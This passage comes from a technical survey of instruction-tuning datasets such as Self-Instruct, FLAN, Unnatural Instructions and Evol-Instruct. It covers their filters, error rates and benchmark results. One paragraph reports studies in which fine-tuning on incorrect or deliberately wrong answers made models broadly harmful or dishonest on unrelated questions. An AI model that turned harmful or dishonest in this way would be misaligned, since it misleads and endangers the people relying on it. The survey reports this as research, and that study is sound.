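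$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

$R$ (recall) is the share of the first text that the second matches, $P$ (precision) is the share of the second text that matches the first, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. When $\beta = 1$, they count equally and the score simplifies to $2\,\text{LCS}/(m+n)$. In one of Lin's examples, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 against "police killed the gunman", while "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 because its words are in a different order.

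Self-Instruct adds a new instruction only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool. Here are three comparisons, with $\beta = 1$:

| Instruction in the pool | New instruction | Words in common, in order | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem about the sea | Write a short story about the sea | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 | Rejected |
| Write a short poem about the sea | Compose verses describing the ocean | 1 | 2/12 = 0.17 | Kept |
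| Translate the sentence into French | Translate the sentence into Finnish | 4 | 8/10 = 0.80 | Rejected |

The filter compares wording rather than meaning. "Compose verses describing the ocean" passes the filter although it asks for almost the same thing as the instruction about a poem, because the only word they share is "the". The filter also rejects translation into Finnish, even though it takes quite different knowledge from translation into French. Filtering does keep the pool from filling up with near-copies, which is a real risk when a model continues a list, but the pool may still contain the same request many times in different words.

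Word overlap takes little compute, which matters because the software has to check each new instruction against the whole pool. For 52,445 accepted instructions, that means about 1.4 billion comparisons. *SeRL* (2025), a method for training models on tasks they generate themselves, still uses the same threshold and rejects instructions that score above 0.7.

Later filters try to compare meanings. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, describes one that converts each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The filter removes instructions whose embeddings are too similar, then uses a language model to check whether the remaining doubtful cases are duplicates. Such a filter would be much more likely to catch the verses about the ocean.

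Self-Instruct also filters out instructions with words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because GPT-3 handles only text. It removes instructions that are too long or too short, duplicate examples, examples with the same input but different responses, and responses that repeat the input. In its version of the length rule, *SeRL* drops instructions of more than 150 words or fewer than three. None of the Self-Instruct filters checks whether a response is correct.

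### The resulting data

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 52,445 |
| Instructions for classification tasks | 11,584 |
| Instructions for other tasks | 40,861 |
| Examples | 82,439 |
| Examples with no input | 35,878 |
| Average length of an instruction | 15.9 words |
| Average length of an input, where there is one | 12.7 words |
| Average length of a response | 18.9 words |

FLAN has many examples of a few dozen tasks, while Self-Instruct has tens of thousands of instructions with an average of 1.6 examples each. Self-Instruct includes many tasks that no research dataset covers, such as writing a letter from a cat's point of view, describing a video game using only verbs, or suggesting how a school could be more eco-friendly. About 22% of its instructions are for classification.

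However, the responses are no longer than those in converted datasets. This is probably because GPT-3 had a limit of 300 tokens for writing examples and the seed tasks in its prompt mostly have short answers. Letting a model invent the tasks widened the range of requests but did not produce the long answers that FLAN lacked.

To measure variety, Wang and colleagues ran a parser over the instructions and looked for a main verb with a direct object, such as "write" with "story". About half of the instructions had this form. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered only 14% of the set. They also compared each new instruction with its closest seed and found that many shared little wording with it. This is partly because the filter removes any instruction with a similarity score of 0.7 or more. Both measures depend on the words used, so neither would detect the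 same request in different words.

### Nearly half of the examples have a fault

One of the researchers checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example each.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Is the instruction a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the response correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. The 54% comes from a sample of 200, so its margin of error is about seven points either way. If the sample is representative, around 38,000 of the 82,439 examples contain an error. Wang and colleagues warn users about these errors in the notes they published with the data, and encourage them to find better filters.

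Some of the faults are strange. One instruction reads "The house on fire! go!" Another is "What is your salary?", and its response is Python code that returns a salary. A third task is to find an author's attitude to part-time work, but its input already gives the answer.

The judging was also fairly lenient. Wang and colleagues list an explanation of how to tie shoelaces as fully valid, although it tells the reader to wrap the lace around the shoe several times and tuck in the end, which doesn't produce an ordinary bow. A stricter judge might well have put the share of correct responses below 58%.

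### How wrong answers can still teach

Fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score on the 119 test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty examples still help because most are partly correct or at least in the right format. In one example, the response to someone who wants to buy a car with bitcoins without revealing their identity gives clear steps but gets the signing of the transaction wrong. A model can still learn from it to answer the question, stay on the subject and end its response.

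GPT-3 wrote the responses after seeing several solved seed tasks, but the training prompts contain only the instruction and its input. This suggests that fine-tuning teaches the model to do from a bare instruction what it could already do after a few examples. That would help even if its answers were no more accurate than the ones it wrote after seeing examples. The gap between performance with and without examples can be very large, as it was for LaMDA-PT in translation. GPT-3 wrote its responses at temperature zero, so the wrong ones are mostly mistakes it would have made anyway.

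An experiment with T5 shows how much of the gain from instruction tuning can come from learning the answer format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a version with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions. Before training, only 27% of its answers to classification tasks were permitted labels. After training on one example per task, 97% were, and accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6%, so the model had apparently learned little except what an answer looks like. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so further training did add something beyond format.

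Kung and Peng also replaced the solved examples in the training prompts with wrongly solved ones. This made almost no difference with at most 50 training examples per task. This result is only indirect evidence about Self-Instruct, because the responses T5 learned to give were still correct.

Studies of mathematical reasoning come closer, since they train models directly on wrong answers. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small base models on step-by-step solutions written by a larger model. One of their tests was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Before fine-tuning, the models could solve almost none of these puzzles.

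| Base model | Trained on solutions with wrong final answers | Trained on solutions with right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

Wrong solutions helped about half as much as correct ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma-2-2B still learned more from the larger model's wrong solutions than from correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues give two reasons: a solution with a wrong final answer often contains many valid steps, and text written by a language model is easier for the student model to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write itself. When they had a model paraphrase the human solutions, the paraphrases worked better than the originals, which supports the second reason.

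The point about similarity applies well to Self-Instruct, in which GPT-3 learns from its own text, but the point about valid steps applies less. A 19-word response has little room for steps, and a wrong label has no correct part.

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on a smaller model's incorrect solutions improved from 30.7% to 43.8% on average. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.3% when trained on incorrect solutions and 53.5% when trained on correct ones. The harm from errors evidently varies a lot.

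Unchecked responses seem to be a serious problem for programming tasks. *SelfCodeAlign*, a 2024 method for training coding models on their own data, reports that earlier attempts to use Self-Instruct for code did worse than training on natural pairs of instructions and responses. Among other changes, it validates the responses, which the original pipeline does not do. Self-Instruct's own experiments also showed that the responses could be better, since GPT-3 improved further when a stronger model rewrote them.

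Wrong answers in the training data are riskier for a model that already follows instructions. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained as an assistant. With as little as 10% incorrect data, the fine-tuned models gave clearly more dangerous outputs than the original. GPT-4o already knew how to answer requests, so fine-tuning presumably brought no gain to offset the damage.

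The kind of wrong answer a model trains on also matters. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had Qwen3.6-27B write deliberately incorrect answers to harmless questions, then rewrite them to be more and more wrong. They fine-tuned the model on answers at each level of wrongness and tested it on unrelated questions. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or dishonest, compared with more than 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics. The lower the probability the original model assigned to the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became.

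Most of Self-Instruct's mistakes should be at the harmless end of this scale, because they are the answers to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. Classification tasks may be an exception, because GPT-3 started from a label and then generated an input to match it. If the input didn't match, the example pairs it with an answer the model might not have given. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test data of this kind.

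### Most of the gain comes early

If the training mainly teaches GPT-3 how to respond to a request, a small number of examples should provide most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of size by fine-tuning GPT-3 on different amounts of the data and comparing the results on 252 new tasks. They wrote these tasks to resemble what people might want from a model in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. A judge rated each response from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid).

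GPT-3 without fine-tuning got no A's on the 252 test tasks. Trained on the 175 seed tasks alone, it got an A on 31.0% of the test tasks. Two successively larger samples of the data raised this to 36.9% and 43.7%, and the full set raised it to 44.4%, which is only two more A's than the sample before it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement nearly levels off after 16,000 instructions.

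The 175 human-written seed tasks alone were enough for about 70% of the A ratings that the full dataset achieved, and the 82,439 generated examples added the other 30%. This is a substantial improvement for $600, but calling Self-Instruct "almost annotation-free" understates how much the small amount of human work contributed. The seeds may also have had an advantage on the 252 test tasks, because people from the same laboratory wrote both. The average ROUGE-L score between a seed instruction and its closest match is 0.34 for the test tasks and 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions.

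Small differences in these ratings don't mean much. The published figures come from one judge, who was also one of the researchers. A second judge agreed only moderately on the exact grades, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two agreed more closely on whether a response was acceptable (A or B), with a kappa of 0.75.

On Super-NaturalInstructions, the score stopped improving much sooner, after hundreds of instructions. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the generated tasks differ from the benchmark's research tasks, and they suggest combining both kinds of data. Kung and Peng's results point to another possible reason. Many of the benchmark's tasks need only a label or a short phrase, so a model can gain a lot by learning the format, which takes few examples.

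### Rare tasks, small models and bias

Wang and colleagues name three limits of their method. The first is that Self-Instruct probably helps most with common requests and may be unreliable for unusual or creative ones, because language models do best on what is common in their pretraining text. The sampling settings may add to this problem. The software chose each token of a new instruction from only the most probable candidates that together made up half of the total probability, which excludes most unusual wordings. A separate penalty on words that had already appeared had somewhat the opposite effect.

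Six of the eight instructions in every prompt come from the 175 seeds. GPT-3 is more likely to propose programming tasks, for example, if the prompt contains some. This keeps the process from drifting far from sensible requests, but it also makes kinds of tasks missing from the seeds less likely to appear in the data.

Self-Instruct also depends on a large model, since one weaker than GPT-3 may not write usable tasks and answers. *Ensemble-Instruct* (2023) found that models of up to 40 billion parameters struggled to produce adequate text with the Self-Instruct pipeline. But its modified procedure, which combined several small models, produced data good enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to outperform the GPT-3 trained with Self-Instruct. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) argues that small models are the better choice for rewriting existing instructions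 into more complex and varied ones, though a person or model still has to write good responses. The need for a large model seems to come more from Self-Instruct's original prompts and filters than from synthetic data in general.

The last limit is bias. Training a model on its own text may strengthen its existing stereotypes, and repeated rounds could amplify them because generated instructions go back into the prompts. Wang and colleagues raise this concern but did not measure it, though they did find that GPT-3 had trouble producing balanced labels. In the grammar task, its tendency to write correct sentences would have skewed the training data if nobody had noticed. The team could correct this only because they knew what a balanced set of labels looked like. The same correction isn't available for an open-ended request, such as a story about a nurse, because it has no list of labels to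 balance.

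## FLAN and Self-Instruct data tested on the same base model

FLAN and Self-Instruct differ in almost every respect except the length of their responses.

| | FLAN | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Existing research datasets | GPT-3, shown examples from 175 seed tasks |
| Author of the responses | Existing datasets, largely written or labeled by people | GPT-3 |
| Human labor | Ten templates per dataset, on top of the work already in the datasets | 175 seed tasks |
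| Number of tasks | 62 datasets | 52,445 instructions |
| Average response | 31 tokens in the later Flan V2 | 29 tokens |
| Examples with a fault | Not reported | 46% of a sample of 200 |
| Intended test | Research tasks of a kind left out of training | Research tasks and 252 requests of the kind users make |

FLAN's published scores come from LaMDA-PT and Self-Instruct's from GPT-3, so they are weak evidence of which data are better. Comparing the data requires training the same base model on each kind separately.

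### GPT-3 trained on converted and self-generated data

In the Self-Instruct paper, Wang, Kordi and colleagues compared their data with two collections closely related to FLAN, though not with FLAN itself. They fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on the Self-Instruct data, the T0 data and the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. They used 82,439 Self-Instruct examples but, to save money, only 50,000 from each of the other collections, chosen to cover all its instructions. Every run used the default settings of OpenAI's fine-tuning service and two passes over the data.

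The test was 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions with 100 examples each. The models got the definition of the task and no solved examples. These are the ROUGE-L scores, multiplied by 100:

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no instruction tuning | 6.8 |
| T5 with 11 billion parameters, no instruction tuning | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 + T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
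| GPT-3 + Super-NaturalInstructions data | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct data + Super-NaturalInstructions data | 51.6 |

The model tuned on Self-Instruct data came within a point of InstructGPT-001, an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and scored two points higher than the model tuned on T0 data. The two-point lead is close to a tie, since it comes from single training runs on different amounts of data. That is still a good result for Self-Instruct, given how little human work went into it.

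The 33-point gain over plain GPT-3 is less impressive than it sounds, because an untuned T5 model with a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters scored 25.7. Much of GPT-3's low score probably came from its failure to stop writing, so almost any demonstrations that taught it to stop would have helped a lot.

The model trained on the benchmark's own training tasks did best by nearly ten points, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues attribute to the similar style and formatting of the training and test tasks. But on the 252 user-style requests, the Self-Instruct model beat both models trained on converted data by a large margin. If acceptable responses with minor errors are counted as successes, it was only five percentage points behind InstructGPT-001.

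The two raters had helped write the 252 instructions. They saw the responses in random order with the models' names hidden, which prevents open favoritism, but their idea of a good answer may still have favored Self-Instruct.

### LLaMA trained on one dataset at a time

Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2023. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of 12 datasets. They put all the data in the same chat format, made two passes over each dataset and updated all of the model's parameters. The datasets included the full Self-Instruct set and a sample of 100,000 examples from Flan V2, FLAN's much larger successor. *OpenDataArena* (2025) has since applied the same design, one base model and one dataset at a time, to more than 120 datasets.

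They tested each model on six benchmarks:

- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, with no solved examples in the prompt.
- GSM, a set of grade-school math problems, with eight worked solutions in the prompt.
- BIG-Bench Hard, with three worked solutions in the prompt.
- TyDiQA, which asks questions in 11 languages about a given passage.
- HumanEval, a programming test. A problem counts as solved if one of ten attempts works.
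- AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 compares each response with one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not tested |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
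| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Human and GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Flan V2 beat Self-Instruct on all five tests with fixed answers. Training on Self-Instruct lowered LLaMA's score on all five, though the drop on GSM was only seven questions out of 200. Self-Instruct was the only one of the 12 datasets to lower the MMLU score. Flan V2 also lowered the programming score, by nearly 12 points.

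With five solved examples in the prompt, the base model scores 46.4 on MMLU, the Flan V2 model 51.2 and the Self-Instruct model 32.1. Flan V2's advantage over the base model falls from 8.3 points to 4.8, so some of it probably came from familiarity with the format, which a few examples can also provide. The examples barely change the Self-Instruct model's score, so unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not fully explain why it scores so low.

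The size of that loss may not be typical. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Self-Instruct data raised its zero-shot MMLU score from 31.5 to 35.6 and lowered its five-shot score by about a point. Oddly, the smaller model ended up ahead of the larger one after the same training. Flan V2 data gave better results than Self-Instruct data at both sizes.

Neither dataset made LLaMA a good assistant. Their AlpacaEval scores of 3.2% and 5.0% are about 26 and 40 wins out of 805, while the same base model reached 70.5% when trained on ShareGPT's chatbot conversations. Self-Instruct scored low even though 252 of the 805 requests are the same ones on which it had done so well with GPT-3. In that earlier test, human raters judged whether a response was satisfactory, but on AlpacaEval a response has to beat one from a much stronger model. A short, adequate answer can therefore satisfy the human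 raters and still lose nearly every AlpacaEval comparison.

### Mixing datasets

Wang, Ivison and colleagues also trained LLaMA on two mixtures, neither of which included the Self-Instruct data. The human mixture combined Flan V2, a set of worked reasoning problems, and two datasets that people wrote from scratch, Dolly and Open Assistant. The second mixture added ShareGPT and two datasets written by OpenAI's models. They called the models trained on this larger mixture Tülu.

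Tülu had the best average of all the 13-billion-parameter models, 45.2 against 42.0 for ShareGPT alone, although it came first on only two of the six tests. Its AlpacaEval score was 14 points below that of ShareGPT alone, so the broader training made the model worse at open-ended requests. The team simply joined the datasets together and left the choice of proportions to later work.

The benefit also shrank as the base model grew. The Tülu mixture raised MMLU by 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but by only 0.5 for the 65-billion-parameter one, and the larger model's BIG-Bench Hard score fell by 3.7. The choice of base model could matter as much as the choice of data. With the same mixture, switching from LLaMA to LLaMA-2 at 7 billion parameters raised the overall average from 38.3 to 45.7.

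In the GPT-3 experiment, combining converted and self-generated data also gave the highest score, 51.6, but this was only 2.1 points higher than the score with Super-NaturalInstructions data alone. Neither study trained a model on FLAN and Self-Instruct data together.

### A judge that prefers long answers

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to judge responses, and GPT-4 appears to choose long and varied ones more often. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a response. Wang, Ivison and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with a program that always chose the response with more distinct tokens, and the program's win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

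Wang, Ivison and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 merely counts words, and datasets with longer responses may also be better ones. But its preference for longer responses can hide real differences between models. GPT-4 gave the 7-billion-parameter Tülu a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on the human mixture (43.4%), yet the larger model seemed to do better when people judged whether each response was acceptable by itself.

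The bias has persisted with newer judges. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes it in response pairs judged by GPT-4.1. In a fifth of the pairs, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat data, the team kept only pairs that differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on some benchmarks, but the team's testers almost always preferred its shorter answers.

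### Errors, short answers and familiar tasks

The other datasets in the LLaMA study help narrow down why Self-Instruct data did so much worse than Flan V2 on MMLU, and why both did so badly on open-ended requests.

| Training data | Who wrote the responses | Average response, in tokens | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 23.6 | 46.4 | 8.4 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29.3 | 30.4 | 5.0 |
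| Flan V2 | Existing datasets | 31.2 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 52.8 | 43.7 | 21.9 |
| Worked reasoning problems | People | 53.2 | 44.2 | 6.0 |
| Dolly | People | 91.3 | 45.6 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant | People | 212.5 | 43.3 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | Various models | 357.8 | 49.3 | 70.5 |

Short responses cannot explain the fall on MMLU by themselves. Unnatural Instructions has even shorter ones, yet it raised LLaMA's score by four points.

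Self-Instruct may also have suffered because GPT-3 wrote its data and LLaMA was trained on it. Unlike GPT-3, which was trained on its own output, LLaMA may be learning mistakes it would otherwise have avoided. That could well add to the harm, but training on another model's text is not harmful in itself, since a different model also wrote Unnatural Instructions. The two studies cannot show how much the change of model mattered, because they used different base models and different tests, and neither had LLaMA generate its own data.

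Wrong answers in the Self-Instruct data are the most likely cause. Wang, Ivison and colleagues also suspect the data's poor quality, because plain GPT-3 generated it and was weaker than the tuned models that generated the other synthetic sets. Alpaca is a cleaner comparison than Unnatural Instructions, whose seeds came from Super-NaturalInstructions and whose tasks may therefore be closer to the benchmarks. Alpaca's data was generated by a method much like Self-Instruct's but with a stronger model, and LLaMA scored 45.0 after training on it.

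The Self-Instruct paper comes closest to testing response quality alone. Wang, Kordi and colleagues kept the generated instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003 rewrite the responses. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten responses did 10 percentage points better on the 252 requests. These responses may also have differed in length and style, so the result does not isolate correctness.

Correct training answers seem to have mattered very little on AlpacaEval. The model trained on Flan V2, whose answers come from established datasets, won slightly less often than the one trained on Self-Instruct, even though nearly half of Self-Instruct's examples contain a fault. Longer training responses generally went with higher win rates, but length doesn't explain all the differences. Baize's responses are almost the same length as those in the worked reasoning problems, yet the model trained on Baize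 won more than three times as often. Baize consists of conversations, which are closer to what AlpacaEval tests. Separating the effects of length and style would require training models on the same requests with answers of different lengths, which neither study did.

Training on short answers can also suppress reasoning the base model was capable of. After training on Super-NaturalInstructions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 37.4 on BIG-Bench Hard when it answered directly, but 3.3 when prompted to reason step by step. The base model had scored about 33 either way.

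The explanation with the most consistent support is that models do better on tasks that resemble their training tasks. This would explain why, with the same GPT-3, Super-NaturalInstructions data gave better results on that benchmark's research tasks but worse results on user requests. A newer experiment in *Olmo 3* also supports this explanation. The team trained an earlier model, OLMo 2, on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then added other datasets to the mix one kind at a time. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

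| Training data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Grade-school math | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 50.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 5.8 |
| Base mix + FLAN | 51.9 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 5.8 |
| Base mix + WildChat | 51.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 19.2 |

Adding FLAN data improved performance on reasoning problems but not on open-ended requests, where adding WildChat more than tripled the score. The two additions raised MMLU scores equally, which suggests FLAN has no special advantage on exam questions once a model has had some instruction tuning. WildChat's responses are probably much longer than FLAN's, so this experiment does not separate the effects of resemblance and length either.

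### What open models train on now

Current developers mostly mix kinds of data, and FLAN is still among them. *Olmo 3* gives the full composition of the SFT data for its Instruct model, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. Grouped by origin, the 2,152,112 prompts divide roughly like this:

| Origin | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted datasets (FLAN and SciRIFF, a set of tasks on scientific papers) | 94,538 | 4% |
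| People wrote both requests and responses (Aya and Open Assistant) | 107,119 | 5% |
| Users wrote the requests, models the responses (WildChat) | 302,406 | 14% |
| Mostly synthetic data for mathematics, code, safety, puzzles, tool use and other skills | 1,648,049 | 77% |

FLAN alone supplies 89,981 prompts, but its responses are so short that they probably make up well below 4% of the text that counts toward the loss. The synthetic group is not sharply defined, since some of its datasets pair existing problems with solutions written by a model. The team also replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with new ones from GPT-4.1.

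The Think version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before it answers, has no FLAN data in its SFT set, although the team used 19,660 FLAN prompts in a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Models wrote practically all the responses to the SFT set's roughly 2.25 million prompts. Even for the prompts from Open Assistant and Aya, the team had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, write new answers. The team trained the Instruct model starting from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so it has learned from both models' SFT sets.

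*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a newer family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, lists 3,707,851 text examples for SFT. Converted datasets make up a larger share here. MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, supplies 156,355 examples, and SciRIFF supplies 66,322. Together with two smaller sets of questions, they make up about 6% of the total. The share rises to 19% if it includes the 482,799 examples listed under WikiQA, a 2015 dataset of questions about Wikipedia. The original WikiQA has only about 3,000 questions, so most of these examples must be later additions. Open Assistant, which people wrote from scratch, makes up 0.2% of the total.

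The Apertus team checks synthetic responses far more strictly than the Self-Instruct pipeline did. For mathematics and some instruction-following tasks, an auxiliary Apertus model tries each problem eight times. Every problem goes into the training data, but only those the model never solves include a chain of reasoning, whose answer the team has verified. The team limits the reasoning data because they had mixed effects in its experiments. They raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the chains degenerated into repetition.

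Examples have also become much longer. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes an SFT run of 22.2 million examples and 40.8 billion tokens, or about 1,800 tokens per example. A Self-Instruct example averages 71 tokens, including the prompt. About half of the response tokens in the pool the Jais team drew from are reasoning that comes before the answer, which neither the original FLAN nor Self-Instruct set out to collect.

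## Later methods for generating instructions

Self-Instruct's requests depend heavily on 175 seeds and are mostly short and simple, and nearly half of its examples contain a fault. Later methods try to improve on this by changing what the model starts from or which part of the example it writes. Their scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but still help compare one kind of data with another.

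### Fifteen seeds and a tuned generator

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich et al., 2022) cut the number of seeds to 15, taken from the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions and divided into five sets of three. Each prompt shows one set, numbered Example 1 to Example 3, and ends with "Example 4". The generator continues with a new instruction, an input and a line of constraints, such as the permitted labels. It writes the answer in a second step.

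The generator was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 that could answer the new tasks without seeing solved examples. Filters removed incomplete and duplicate examples, leaving 68,478. These all had the seeds' stiff format, so the team had a model reword each instruction more freely, for example as "What is the punchline to the following joke?" Combining the new wordings with the existing inputs and answers brought the total to 240,670 examples.

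Using an instruction-tuned generator mattered much more for the answers than for the requests. In a test with 2,000 training examples, T5 scored 48.7 on Super-NaturalInstructions when the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 generated both, and 44.2 when plain GPT-3 generated only the requests. When GPT-3 generated the answers too, the score fell to 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 kept generating text after the answer was complete. Self-Instruct got usable answers from GPT-3 by putting solved seed tasks in the prompt.

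For the main comparison, Honovich and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on equal amounts of generated and human-made data, then on the larger set that included rewordings. LMentry is a test of basic language abilities.

| Training data | Examples | Super-NaturalInstructions | Held-out T0 tasks | BIG-Bench Hard, original format | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
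| Super-NaturalInstructions | 64,000 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 64,000 | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions with rewordings | 240,670 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

The model tuned on human-made data did best only on that data's own benchmark. The large differences on BIG-Bench Hard come mostly from how the prompts were worded. When the prompts phrased the same tasks as questions with instructions, all three tuned models scored between 29.4 and 29.7.

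In a sample of 200 generated examples, 56.5% were fully correct, close to the 54% for Self-Instruct. The two teams may have judged correctness by different standards, but the similar rates make it less likely that errors alone explain why the datasets had opposite effects on LLaMA's MMLU score.

The choice of seeds still affects the data. In one of the five sets, only one of the three examples had constraints, and a model trained on data from that set scored 41.9, against 46 to 47 for the others.

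### Rewriting requests to make them harder

Human annotators tire, and few are experts, so most of the instructions they write are easy. Evol-Instruct, the method introduced in *WizardLM* (2023), has a model rewrite existing instructions. *WizardLM* started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and used ChatGPT to rewrite them.

For each instruction, the software picks one of six prompts at random. Five are for making the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding data such as code or a table. The rewrite should be only "a bit harder" and add no more than 10 to 20 words, since a dataset full of extremely complex instructions might make the trained model worse at ordinary ones. The sixth is for creating a new, rarer instruction in the same field, with similar length and difficulty.

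Here is an invented instruction after two rewrites:

| Round | Prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Write a recipe for vegetable soup. |
| 1 | Add a constraint | Write a recipe for vegetable soup that is safe for a guest who can't eat onion or garlic. |
| 2 | Require more reasoning | Write a recipe for vegetable soup that is safe for a guest who can't eat onion or garlic. Then work out how much of each ingredient to buy for seven people if the recipe serves four. |

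With the sixth prompt, the first instruction might have become "Write a recipe for chilled sour cherry soup".

ChatGPT then answers the new instruction. The software rejects a rewrite if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, or if it copies phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the prompt. It also rejects rewrites whose answers have no content, or are under 80 words and contain "sorry", a sign that ChatGPT could not answer properly. After a rejection, the original instruction returns to the pool for another attempt in the next round. Four rounds produced 250,000 instructions, and ChatGPT's ratings of their difficulty rose with each round.

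The team trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 of the Evol-Instruct examples, called the result WizardLM, and compared it mainly with Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. Ten annotators ranked the models' answers to 218 new instructions without knowing which model had produced each answer. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on these instructions and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's 80 test questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, WizardLM beat Alpaca on the new instructions by 6.2%.

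WizardLM lost to ChatGPT overall, winning 28.0% of comparisons and losing 40.8%. But on the hardest instructions, the annotators preferred WizardLM by 42.9% to 35.0%, while GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT. *WizardLM* attributes the disagreement to people's preference for tidy formatting and code that runs. The annotators' result may well be chance, because the hard group is only part of a set of 218 instructions and it would be strange for a small model to surpass its teacher on the hardest ones.

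Rewriting increases the difficulty of the instructions more than it broadens the subjects they cover. Five of the six prompts keep the original subject, so a subject missing from Alpaca's instructions will probably stay missing.

### Writing the request for an existing answer

The web contains a lot of text that would be a good response to some instruction. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu et al., 2023) used a model to write that instruction. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers take a sentence written by a person and use a model to generate a foreign sentence that it could be a translation of.

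The procedure uses LLaMA and 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant:

1. Fine-tune LLaMA on the examples in reverse, so that it learns to write an instruction when given the response.
2. Give this model 502,000 passages from English web pages and have it write an instruction for each.
3. Fine-tune another copy of LLaMA on the same examples in the usual direction, and have it grade every new pair out of five.
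4. Fine-tune LLaMA again on the best pairs and the human examples, and use this better model to repeat the grading.
5. Train the final model, Humpback, on the 3,200 human examples and the 41,821 pairs with the highest grades.

For a web passage about the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts of diamond and their place in 1920s fashion, the model generated the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." The instruction fits fairly well but not perfectly, since the passage names a different cut as the favorite and then describes these three.

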